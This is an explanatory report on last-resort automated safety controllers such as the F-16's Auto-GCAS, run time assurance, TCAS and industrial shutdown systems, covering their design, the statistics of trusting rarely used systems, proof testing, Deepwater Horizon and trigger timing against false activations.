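# Last-resort automated controllers: how far to trust them, what overlapping safeguards do to their value, and how to prepare people for them

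## What is a last-resort automated controller, and how does it work?

A last-resort automated controller takes control of a vehicle, machine or industrial process only when people and ordinary controls have failed to remove a danger. Some fighter aircraft have one that pulls them out of a dive just before they would hit the ground. Many cars have one that brakes when the driver has not noticed a queue of traffic ahead, and chemical plants have shutdown systems that close valves when pressure climbs too high. These controllers rarely act, which makes them hard to judge. A pilot may never see the system act in a whole career, but still has to decide whether to leave it switched on.

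A warning system also stays quiet until danger is near, but it works only if a person is conscious, notices the alarm, believes it and makes the right move in time. Ordinary automation, such as an autopilot holding altitude or a cruise control holding speed, operates the controls continuously, so its users can see every day how well it performs. A last-resort controller also operates the controls directly, but its users get almost no such evidence because it acts only when danger is near.

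### From warnings to automatic recovery on the F-16

The best-documented example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) of the F-16 fighter. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, a crash in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) attributes a quarter of the US Air Force's fighter losses over forty years to such crashes.

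The Air Force tried warnings first. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react and turn the aircraft, but fighters fly low on purpose, so early warnings are often needless. Pilots learned to ignore them. Others missed them because they were overloaded, fixed on a target, disoriented or unconscious. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2011) acknowledge in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that ground warnings reduced these crashes in aviation at large, but they also cite a 2005–06 Defense Department study which found that the rate had not changed despite the many warning systems added. Both papers include authors from the organisations that developed Auto-GCAS, so some enthusiasm for the automatic solution is to be expected, but that hardly affects the central point that an alarm can't help an unconscious pilot.

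Engineers began work on Auto-GCAS in the mid-1980s. The first version used a radar altimeter, which measured the distance to the ground directly below and could not detect a mountain in front. In the early 1990s they replaced this with a stored digital map of terrain heights, and the Air Force began to field the system in the autumn of 2014, as Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, announced. Griffin and colleagues describe a cycle that the software repeats throughout the flight:

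1. The navigation system fixes the aircraft's position, and the software places that position on the terrain map.
2. The software selects an area of the map ahead of the aircraft, usually in the shape of a fan. In a turn the fan leans into the turn. In a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction. The software divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which reduces the landscape to a two-dimensional profile.
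3. It computes the path that the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that instant: a roll until the wings are level, then a pull-up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
4. It lays this path over the terrain profile. If the path touches the profile at any point, the software requests a recovery, which pilots call a fly-up.
5. The flight controls carry out the roll and the pull, and return control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

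In the third step, the software tests the escape path. The pilot's current path does not trigger a recovery by itself, so an F-16 can dive straight at a hillside without intervention as long as a roll and pull would still clear the hill with some margin. The system acts when that escape is about to become impossible, by which time an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already.

An incident over Arizona in May 2016 shows the sequence. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g and the aircraft fell into a dive from above 17,000 feet. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out "altitude", then "pull up". The instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted over the radio three times for the student to recover. The pilot, the cockpit warning and the instructor had each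 failed to stop the dive before the controller acted. According to The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death*, Auto-GCAS began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, the student regained consciousness and pulled harder than the system was pulling, and the aircraft bottomed out about 2,900 feet above the ground. The event took just under 30 seconds. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system, each count about a dozen aircraft saved.

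Auto-GCAS's designers ranked its requirements in order: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. When these conflict, the higher requirement takes priority and the system goes inactive. It will not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. Separate integrity monitors check the health of its components so that it does not act on bad data. Without them, in an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a navigation fault could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, choose smaller safety margins for low flying or switch the whole system off. An idle Auto-GCAS can therefore mean either that there is no danger or that the protection is absent, and the pilot needs some way to tell which.

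### The general pattern

Leaving out the terrain maps and the aerodynamics, four parts remain, and most last-resort controllers have some form of each:

- a monitor, which measures the state of the machine and forecasts where it is heading;
- a trigger, the rule that fixes when to intervene;
- a recovery action, usually simple and worked out in advance;
- a handback, the rule for returning control.

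Designs differ most in what action they take and when they hand back control. Auto-GCAS, the F-16 system, has a single manoeuvre, whereas its counterpart for mid-air collisions chooses among nine. Some controllers return control as soon as the trigger condition clears. Others, called latched controllers, keep it until a separate condition is met, such as a clear flight path, as in Auto-GCAS, or a reset by a human operator.

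Control engineers call the general theory of such arrangements run time assurance. Control is divided between a primary controller, which pursues the task, and a simpler mechanism, which passes the primary controller's commands through unchanged unless they threaten a safety limit. The primary controller can be a human pilot, a complicated piece of software or a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues treat all three alike because the assurance mechanism does not depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands.

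To see why that can work, take a car approaching a wall. The car has broken no safety rule until it touches the wall, but at some point before then the crash becomes certain. If the brakes can slow the car by at most *a* metres per second every second, a car moving at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At a distance *d* from the wall, the highest safe speed is therefore

*v* = √(2*ad*).

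With *a* = 8 and *d* = 25 metres, this comes to 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. A car doing 30 metres per second at the same spot has not hit anything yet, but it needs 56 metres to stop and has only 25. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the *constraint set*, all states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, from the smaller *safe set*, the states from which the backup can still prevent anything from going wrong. The backup has to take over before the car leaves the safe set, because if it waited until the edge of the constraint set, it would start braking only as the car reached the wall.

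At each time step, the mechanism calculates the state to which the primary controller's command would lead. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through; otherwise, the backup takes over. A car that starts in the safe set never leaves it, whatever the primary controller commands, because the mechanism checks each command before passing it and engineers define the set so that the backup keeps the car inside. Engineers can compute the safe set in advance, as in the braking formula, or have the machine simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation and check that it ends safely. Auto-GCAS runs the simulation because nobody could tabulate every combination of speed, attitude and terrain.

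The proof is about a model, and real machines depart from their models. If the road is icy, *a* is no longer 8 and the guarantee no longer holds. Some designs allow for this by computing a range of possible futures instead of one, but they intervene earlier as a result. Sensors can also fail, and the monitor and the switch are software that somebody has to verify. Hobbs and colleagues discuss this problem, and the usual answer is to keep that software simple enough to verify thoroughly. They also caution that run time assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

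The simplest version of the idea is the Simplex architecture, in which a switch gives the backup either full command or none. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to engineers' need to try out new and complex controllers on safety-critical equipment without endangering the equipment. Simplex pairs two different controllers because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, copies of the same controller can share a design fault. The two need not be equally capable, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to the design. An aircraft's backup, for example, can be limited to a roll and a pull-up because it does not have to fly the mission. An alternative to the switch is a filter that changes each command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe. The filter avoids sudden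 jolts but needs more computation. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies the mathematics behind such filters to an experimental F-16.

### Related systems in aircraft, cars and plants

On airliners and business jets, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) interrogates the transponders of surrounding aircraft every second. It first alerts the crew to a nearby aircraft and then, if the risk persists, issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Training slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2012) put the threshold for these instructions at 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach, depending on altitude. When both aircraft carry the current version, TCAS II, the units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. About 30,000 aircraft worldwide have the system, according to *Traffic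 Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (Suchy, 2024).

It is debatable whether TCAS is a last-resort automated controller. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin* (2002), from the European air navigation agency, describes it as a last resort safety net, and its monitor and trigger are fully automatic. But the crew normally flies the escape manoeuvre, and the protection depends on how promptly and accurately they follow the instruction. On a strict definition, TCAS is a very specific warning. It is still a useful comparison because its monitor does the same job as Auto-GCAS's, while the recovery normally depends on a person.

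Emergency autoland is for light aircraft and small jets whose pilot has become incapacitated. A passenger presses a button, or the system starts by itself when the pilot stops responding. It then selects a runway, flies there, lands and stops the aircraft. Unlike Auto-GCAS, it is designed to finish the flight rather than hand control back in the air.

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, a camera or both to measure how far away an obstacle ahead is and how fast the car is approaching it. If the driver brakes too late or too weakly, the system applies the brakes. This is the car-and-wall problem above, except that the obstacle may also be moving.

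An industrial safety shutdown system generally has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the plant's everyday controls. When a measurement such as pressure or temperature crosses a set limit, the system stops the process or isolates part of it. It typically keeps the shutdown in place until operators have found the cause and reset the system.

### Terms for failure, trust and reliance

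A *demand* is an occasion when the last-resort controller is needed because the danger is real and nothing ahead of the controller has removed it. The dive over Arizona was a demand, unlike thousands of uneventful flights with the system switched on. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the controller does not do its job on such an occasion. If that probability is 0.01 and demands occur once every ten years, the controller will fail to prevent an accident about once every thousand years on average. The probability does not include how often demands occur, which depends on the people and equipment ahead of the controller.

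A *missed activation* is a demand on which the system acts too late or not at all. It counts as missed even if every component worked as designed, as when an F-16 is about to hit the ground while a landing lock-out keeps Auto-GCAS inactive. A *false activation* is an intervention when there was no danger, or one so early that the person in control would have dealt with the danger. The second case matters to pilots, because a fly-up in front of a real mountain can still count as false if the pilot had seen the mountain and was about to turn.

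Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, define *trust* as a person's willingness to accept vulnerability in relation to something else, in this case a machine. *Reliance* is what the person does or doesn't do because the machine is there. Questionnaires can measure stated trust but not reliance, which shows only in behaviour, and the two may differ. One pilot might praise Auto-GCAS in an interview but switch it off before flying low, while another might express doubts about it but fly closer to the ground now that it is installed. Niedober and colleagues use the standard terms *misuse* for relying on automation beyond what it can do, and *disuse* for rejecting help that it could give. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how well the system performs in the given situation. A pilot with calibrated trust would count on Auto-GCAS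 after a blackout at altitude but expect no help from it during landing.

In all these systems, a machine backs up a person. Many other automated systems work the other way round. The machine does the driving or flying, and a person, the *human fallback*, must take over when the automation fails or reaches its limits. Engineers use the word "backup" for both, although the two jobs have little in common. The Auto-GCAS software recalculates its escape path throughout the flight, so a path is ready when it is needed. A driver whose car has steered itself for an hour must notice that something is wrong, work out what, and act, perhaps within a few seconds. However, a person may cope with a danger that nobody foresaw, while the software can handle only those its designers specified. TCAS combines the two arrangements in a single encounter, because the machine backs up the air traffic controllers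 and the crew, and the crew must then carry out its instruction.

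## How much trust can a system earn if it hardly ever acts?

According to the latest official count, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, Auto-GCAS has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An F-16 colonel told the aviation site Fighter Sweep that "the documented saves are impressive." But 11 is too small a sample to prove much, as some simple arithmetic shows.

### What 11 successes can show

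Assume for now that those 11 events were the only demands so far and that the system met them all. If it fails each demand independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system that fails one time in ten would still meet all 11 demands about 31% of the time, so 11 successes can't rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

To find out what they can rule out, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. They then reject anything higher, with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

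*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. For 11 clean demands the bound is about 24%. The true figure may well be far lower, but the 11 successes alone cannot show that. Getting the bound down to 1% takes 299 clean demands. Emergency autoland, which landed an aircraft in a real emergency for the first time in 2025, began with a record of one, and one success leaves the bound at 95%.

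Waiting for more demands is slow. An earlier release from the Air Force Research Laboratory counted ten aircraft saved, the latest in July 2020, or about 1.7 a year. At that pace the 299th demand would arrive some 175 years after the system entered service. The wait will shorten as the fleet grows. Taiwan plans to finish equipping its F-16s by the end of 2027, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), and Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin will supply the system for Israeli F-16s. But the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes a programme of upgrades as well as expansion, and a success in 2015 is evidence about a later version only if the upgrades did not change the relevant parts.

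The laboratory also attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into terrain and claims that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98% of those. The 98% is an estimate of how many accidents of a familiar kind the system could prevent, not a success rate in service. Even with a perfect service record, it would take 149 demands to support a failure bound of 2%. The estimate also depends on assumptions about whether the system would have been fitted, switched on and working on the day. Those conditions failed in the two crashes described next.

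### The crashes that a count of saves leaves out

A count of saves leaves out failures, so nobody can work out a failure rate from it without also knowing the number of demands. If one system met all 11 of its demands and another met only 11 of 22, both manufacturers could truthfully announce 11 aircraft saved.

The published record of Auto-GCAS saves does not include the number of times the system was needed. The accident study behind the Air Force programme had a similar gap. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* recounts how Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the halted programme in 2003 and found that the study gave no denominators. Once he obtained the flying hours, it became clear that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots were incapacitated or reacted too slowly to avoid the ground. That finding helped to revive the programme.

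At least one F-16 has crashed despite having a working Auto-GCAS. It flew into the ground at night on 1 December 2014, about three months after the system entered service, and the pilot was killed. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a combat flight that had to return because the wingman's landing gear door malfunctioned. The pilot, a qualified instructor, was flying 1,000 feet below the minimum altitude before the approach began. He then descended from 3,000 feet above sea level to the ground, at 1,680 feet, in 32 seconds. He did not try to stop the descent until the last second, when he pulled up hard.

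Flight data showed that every ground-avoidance function was working normally. But the pilot had put the landing gear handle down, which locks out Auto-GCAS so that the aircraft can land. This also disabled the spoken "altitude" warning and two other ground-avoidance functions. The only warning left was a small flashing altitude figure in the corner of the display in front of him. The aircraft came down 9.5 nautical miles short of the runway.

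The crash counts as a missed activation even though the system had no fault. Adding it to the record gives one failure in 12 demands, so the best estimate of the failure rate is 8%, with a 95% upper bound of about 34%. One crash changes these figures that much because the record contains so few demands.

*Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) reports that a fighter crashed after partly losing electrical power. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that the trouble began 11 seconds after take-off and that essential systems, including the inertial navigation system and Auto-GCAS, started to fail in less than 30 seconds. This case is harder to classify because nobody can say whether a working Auto-GCAS would have helped. The crash does show that one electrical fault can disable the pilot's instruments and the backup together, which engineers call a common-cause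 failure. Huang Yang-de, a former F-16 instructor, raised the same possibility after Taiwan lost an F-16 that did not have Auto-GCAS in January 2026. He told NOWnews that the system takes its data from the mission computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed.

Crashes that Auto-GCAS failed to prevent take some effort to find, because accident boards mainly explain why an aircraft crashed. In April 2018 a pilot of the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, lost consciousness during a practice manoeuvre that reached 8.56 g and hit the ground roughly five seconds later. The summary of the Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* attributes the crash to the loss of consciousness and does not mention Auto-GCAS. Anyone compiling a full record would have to establish whether the system was fitted and active, and whether the aircraft had enough height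 left to recover.

The count of saves can also be too high. NOWnews describes a Taiwanese pilot who blacked out in December 2025 while his aircraft, which had no Auto-GCAS, fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. He came round after repeated radio calls from his wingman, recovered and flew home. With the system on board, a similar event might have ended in an automatic recovery and been counted as a save. Even witnesses may not know whether the pilot or the system recovered the aircraft. Major Luke O'Sullivan, an instructor who watched his student's aircraft pull out of a dive, told Shapiro that he couldn't tell at first which it was. The recording of the cockpit display provided the answer.

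The Air Force's own forecast gives a hint that this matters. Shapiro reports that the Air Force used historical accident rates to predict that Auto-GCAS would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. The laboratory already counts 12 pilots saved. Perhaps the forecast was too low, or perhaps some of those pilots would have recovered unaided.

Comparing crashes per flying hour before and after the system arrived would avoid most of these problems. A missed activation would count as a crash, and an unnecessary recovery would add nothing to the benefit. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the laboratory, came close to a claim about crash rates when he said that Auto-GCAS had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions". The laboratory limits his remark to the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 aircraft, and the F-16 that crashed in December 2014 was a Block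 50. Because he said "essentially", one crash does not refute him, but testing the claim would require published flying hours and an allowance for changes in training and missions over the same period.

### What test flights add

Engineers could see the system work in flight tests without waiting for emergencies. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a campaign at Edwards Air Force Base in California included 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, the last of them over Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. Shapiro reports 103 flights and 1,670 recoveries, "without a single failure", during the laboratory's development and testing, which ended in autumn 2010.

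With 1,670 in the formula, the 95% bound drops to about 0.18%, or one failure in 560. That is less than a hundredth of the bound from 11 saves, but it is much too optimistic to apply directly to real demands.

One reason is that the recoveries were not independent. Shapiro's figures work out to about 16 recoveries per flight, so many of them shared the same aircraft, crew, weather and terrain. A fault that appears only over a badly mapped valley somewhere else could have gone undetected. Another reason is that the test teams chose the conditions. They triggered the system on purpose, with an alert crew on board and an aircraft whose equipment they had every reason to check. In real use, the system is needed without warning, perhaps after years of squadron maintenance, when the pilot is unconscious or looking elsewhere.

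It helps to split the chance of success into two parts:

chance of success = *A* × *R*.

Here *A* is the chance that the system is on, healthy and free to act when the danger comes, and *R* is the chance that the recovery works when the system is available. Test recoveries are good evidence about *R* but much weaker evidence about *A*, because a test team normally makes sure that the system is available before diving at a mountain. If *R* is 0.998 and *A* is 0.95, the overall chance of success is 0.948, and thousands more test recoveries would hardly change it. The system was unavailable in both the 2014 and 2023 crashes, because the landing gear handle had disabled it in one case and an electrical fault had in the other.

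The tests still make it very unlikely that the basic manoeuvre is unsound, which 11 saves could not have shown. A blackout at altitude in a healthy aircraft is also quite close to what the engineers tested.

### How far testing can go for software

If 1,670 recoveries are not enough, engineers can run millions in simulation. Two papers from 1993 explain why even this has limits. Both deal with software that must be extremely reliable, such as an airliner's flight controls, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

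Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examines the available statistical methods. Testing one copy of a program for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years, and testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. Extrapolating from the failures found and fixed during development requires far more data than anyone can collect at such low failure rates. Engineers could also combine several separately written programs and multiply their small failure probabilities, but this works only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do takes about as much testing as the original problem.

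Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, partly by a Bayesian route, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. Take an observer with no prior reason to favour one failure rate over another, who then sees a program run for a time *t* without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time *x* without failing is

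*t* / (*t* + *x*).

After a thousand hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another thousand without failure, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of running another million. On this view, a clean record supports a forecast about as long as the record itself, and a much longer forecast must rest on something other than the tests.

One reply is that a last-resort controller rarely needs such extreme reliability, because it acts rarely and behind other safeguards. A failure probability of one in a thousand per demand is often good enough. Showing that takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, which is practical in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini did not object to modest claims of this kind. But it is hard to make the simulated demands resemble the real ones, because engineers who overlooked a situation when writing the software may well leave it out of the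 simulator too.

Another reply draws on evidence from outside testing. A small program that engineers have analysed line by line, or proved correct mathematically, may contain no faults at all. Littlewood himself later explored this possibility with John Rushby in work on software that is "possibly perfect". Suppose that, before any tests, an assessor thinks there is an even chance that a program is faultless, and that if it isn't, it fails on 1% of demands. After 300 clean demands, the probability that it is faultless rises to

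0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99^300) ≈ 0.95.

If the possible fault would cause a failure much less often, say on one demand in 10,000, the 300 tests barely change the assessor's opinion. But a fault that rare would also do little damage in a backup that acts once or twice a year.

This reply is persuasive for controllers that are simple enough to analyse fully. It depends on the initial "even chance", which has to come from the quality of the analysis, not from the tests. A proof of correctness also covers only what engineers wrote in the specification. In December 2014 the Auto-GCAS software stayed off with the landing gear handle down, as its specification required, and a mathematical proof would have confirmed that it was behaving correctly.

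### Hidden faults and proof tests

Valves stick, batteries drain and sensors drift while a safety system sits idle, though its software does not wear out. People notice such faults quickly in a machine that runs every day, but in an idle system they can stay hidden until the system is next needed. Industrial plants therefore schedule *proof tests*, which exercise the system to find them.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that hidden faults appear at a constant average rate λ per year, and that technicians test every *T* years and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the chance that a fault is present is close to zero. It then climbs to about λ*T* just before the next one. A demand can come at any time in between, so the average probability of failure on demand is about

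λ*T* / 2.

With λ = 0.02, or one fault every fifty years on average, the formula gives 0.01 for yearly tests. It gives 0.05 for five-yearly tests of the same equipment, so a plant that skips four of every five yearly tests makes its system five times as likely to fail when needed. The formula is an approximation that works when λ*T* is small, and it covers a single component. Engineers add up the results for the sensor, the logic and the valve, because the system needs all of them.

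The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, sorts the results into four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. The table gives its bands for systems that face no more than one demand a year. The last column, which is not part of the standard, applies the formula for clean demands to the upper limit of each band.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Clean demands needed for 95% confidence |
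|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 |

A plant whose safety system is called on once a year will never see enough demands to confirm SIL 3 from its own experience. Engineers instead calculate the level from component failure rates and test intervals, so it can be trusted only if the calculation includes the ways systems actually fail.

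According to Dowell, Massello and colleagues (2019), in *SIL-3, SIL-2, and Unicorns*, the standard calculation of a safety system's reliability covers hardware and usually omits specific mistakes by the people who test and maintain it. For example, a technician may close the valve that connects a pressure sensor to the pipe, test the sensor, and forget to open the valve again. The sensor still works, but it can't measure the pressure in the pipe. Operators may also bypass a shutdown function to get through a difficult start-up, as they did in 2008 at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. A vessel there overheated and exploded. The explosion killed two people and happened 80 feet from a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical.

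Dowell and colleagues put the typical probability of such a mistake at about 0.01, roughly the whole allowance for SIL 2 and ten times the allowance for SIL 3. Suppose that each proof test carries this risk of leaving the system disabled until the next one. With the equipment above, yearly testing then gives about 0.01 from hardware plus 0.01 from human error, or 0.02 in total. Monthly testing cuts the hardware part to less than 0.001 but leaves the human part unchanged, for a total of about 0.011. Getting the total below 0.01 requires better tests rather than more frequent ones, for example by having a second person check that every valve is open again.

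The paper comes from process-safety consultants, who concede that industry needs more data on how much these errors dominate. They cite measurements from one well-run American site, Savannah River, where technicians miscalibrated instruments about 0.7% of the time and failed to restore equipment after maintenance about 0.5% of the time. Even those rates are several times too high for SIL 3 unless something catches the errors.

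Vaudrey and de Salis (2017), in *Functional Safety*, add that plants with too many safety functions often test them badly or too rarely, and so get less protection than they were designed to have. They also note that the calculations assume the safety system is rarely needed, which was not true at the Buncefield fuel depot, where operators had come to rely on it to stop tanks filling.

Continuous self-checks can help because they cut the time a fault stays hidden from months to seconds. But they find only the faults their designers thought to look for, and somebody has to be able to see the result.

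### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing eleven workers. A blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves and rams for closing the well, stood on the seabed. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades built to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. An emergency function called the deadman was supposed to close the ram automatically if the preventer lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig.

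Two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could each trigger the ram. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found faults in both. A wiring error had drained a battery in the blue pod, so the pod could not act. The rig's crew could not monitor the pods' battery charge from the surface.

The yellow pod had a different wiring error and a different flat battery. WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says* explains that these two faults cancelled out. A solenoid, an electrically operated valve, had two coils that were meant to pull together but were wired to pull against each other. With both coils powered, the valve would have stayed shut. Because one battery was flat, only one coil pulled, and the valve could open. The board concluded that the yellow pod was probably able to operate the ram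 that night.

This case fits the proof-test formula poorly, because the formula assumes that every fault makes matters worse. The yellow pod could have passed a test in that condition. A technician who then replaced the flat battery, as good maintenance requires, would have disabled the pod. To find the wiring error, someone would have had to test each coil separately and then both together. *Board faults key device in BP oil spill* (Borenstein, 2014) reports the board's conclusion that the device had multiple failures and that nobody had tested it properly.

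The preventer failed to seal the well because the drill pipe had buckled, according to ENR's *CSB on Deepwater Horizon pipe buckling caused blowout preventer failure*, so the wiring and batteries don't explain the failure. The bent pipe was off-centre in the opening, where the blades couldn't cut it cleanly. The board attributed the buckling to a mechanism it called "effective compression", and ISHN's *CSB says another Deepwater Horizon-like accident could occur unless industry makes changes* reports its warning that the same thing could defeat other preventers still in use. A proof test could have found the bad wiring and flat batteries, but finding the pipe problem would have required testing the ram on a pipe bent by the forces of a blowout.

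## When should it act, and what do false activations cost?

Making a last-resort controller act earlier usually reduces missed activations, but it also makes the controller act more often when nobody needs it. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes the same trade-off for car collision warnings: an earlier alert gives the driver more time but is more likely to be unnecessary. An automatic controller can wait longer than a warning because it doesn't have to allow for a person's reaction time. How much longer depends on how hard it can brake or pull.

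The car in the earlier example, approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, needs 25 metres to stop. Suppose the driver prefers to brake half as hard, and so normally starts 50 metres away. If the system brakes before the 50-metre mark, it interrupts a driver who was about to act, and if it waits until after the 25-metre mark, the car hits the wall. The car travels between the two marks in 1.25 seconds, which is the window in which the system has to act. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second instead of 8, the car needs 40 metres to stop and the window shrinks to half a second. On snow, where the figure is 3, it needs 67 metres. The last chance to stop then comes before the driver's usual braking point, so a system that saves the car will seem premature to a driver who hasn't noticed the snow.

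### The nuisance budget

The developers of Auto-GCAS measured this window in flight. Lyons and colleagues describe how pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and began a recovery by hand when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated how anxious they had been at that moment, and the ratings showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The team used these flights to work out the point after which pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery premature. The *nuisance budget* is the time between that point and the last moment at which a maximum-performance recovery would still clear the ground.

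Earlier efforts had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide to urgency. An aircraft 2,000 feet above flat ground has 40 seconds left if it is descending at 50 feet per second, but two seconds if it is diving at 1,000. The team found that a single equation for time fitted the pilots' judgements well, and that it should work for other aircraft because the recovery calculation already includes what each aircraft can do. But pilots added a margin when they were less sure of the situation, for instance in turbulence or poor visibility. The measurements came from a flight-test programme, and less practised pilots may want to pull up sooner.

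Lyons and colleagues sum up the pilots' requirements as "aggressive and timely". The two go together because, as in the car example, a system that can brake harder can wait longer. A gentle automatic recovery would have to start early, while the pilot could still fly a sharper one.

The nuisance budget quantifies the rule against interfering with the mission, which the designers ranked below doing no harm but above preventing collisions. In the Air Force wording that Shapiro quotes, doing no harm means the system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight or exceed its own limits or the pilot's. The rule against interference requires the system to leave pilots free to fly low, use weapons against ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and keep close formation. A system that never acted would satisfy both rules, so ranking them above preventing collisions means accepting some crashes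 that an earlier or less restricted trigger might have prevented.

Automatic systems in light aircraft have to begin a pull-up earlier than the F-16's because their pull is weaker. Certified autopilots in light aircraft generally pull less than 2 g, against 5 g for the F-16 system, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a contractor's proposal to the FAA for certifying such systems. Engineers can recover some of the lost time by giving the software several escape routes. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports tests, done for the FAA, of a system that continuously predicts a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. The system takes over only when the last remaining safe route is about to become unsafe.

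LeClair and colleagues suggest that a civilian system could acceptably act when an average pilot would have between 4 and 10 seconds left to react. Air Force test teams treat more than 8 seconds as routine and less than 2.5 as high risk, and they want a trusted automatic recovery system for anything below 1.5. The Air Force figures assume alert crews on planned dives, and LeClair and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has statistically validated the associated crash probabilities.

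Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, turn "aggressive and timely" into mathematics. If *h*(*t*) is the aircraft's height above the terrain during a recovery, a recovery is nuisance-free when

minimum of *h*(*t*) = *h*_buffer,

and at least one control command stays at its permitted maximum until the closest approach. In other words, the aircraft pulls as hard as it may and comes exactly as close to the ground as the chosen buffer allows. Their controller avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulations, without nuisance activations. But the simulations started with the aircraft in a dive, so they tested how well the controller timed a recovery that was needed. They could say little about how often it would interrupt an ordinary flight.

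### Why most activations can be false

Even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms if real dangers are rare, as Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, point out. Suppose that a real danger arises once every 100,000 hours, that the system detects 99% of them, and that it also activates falsely once every 1,000 hours. Over 100,000 hours it will then produce 0.99 real activations on average and 100 false ones. The share of activations that are real is

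0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%.

Detecting every danger would hardly help, because the 100 false activations would remain and only about 1% of activations would be real. For half to be real, false activations would have to fall about a hundredfold, to the same rate as real ones: 0.99 per 100,000 hours, or one every 101,000 hours. For 90% to be real, they would have to fall to one every 909,000 hours.

Over a 3,000-hour career with the original system, a pilot can expect three false activations and has about a 3% chance of ever facing the danger the system guards against. It makes sense that the test pilots Lyons and colleagues interviewed cared most about false alarms when deciding whether to trust Auto-GCAS.

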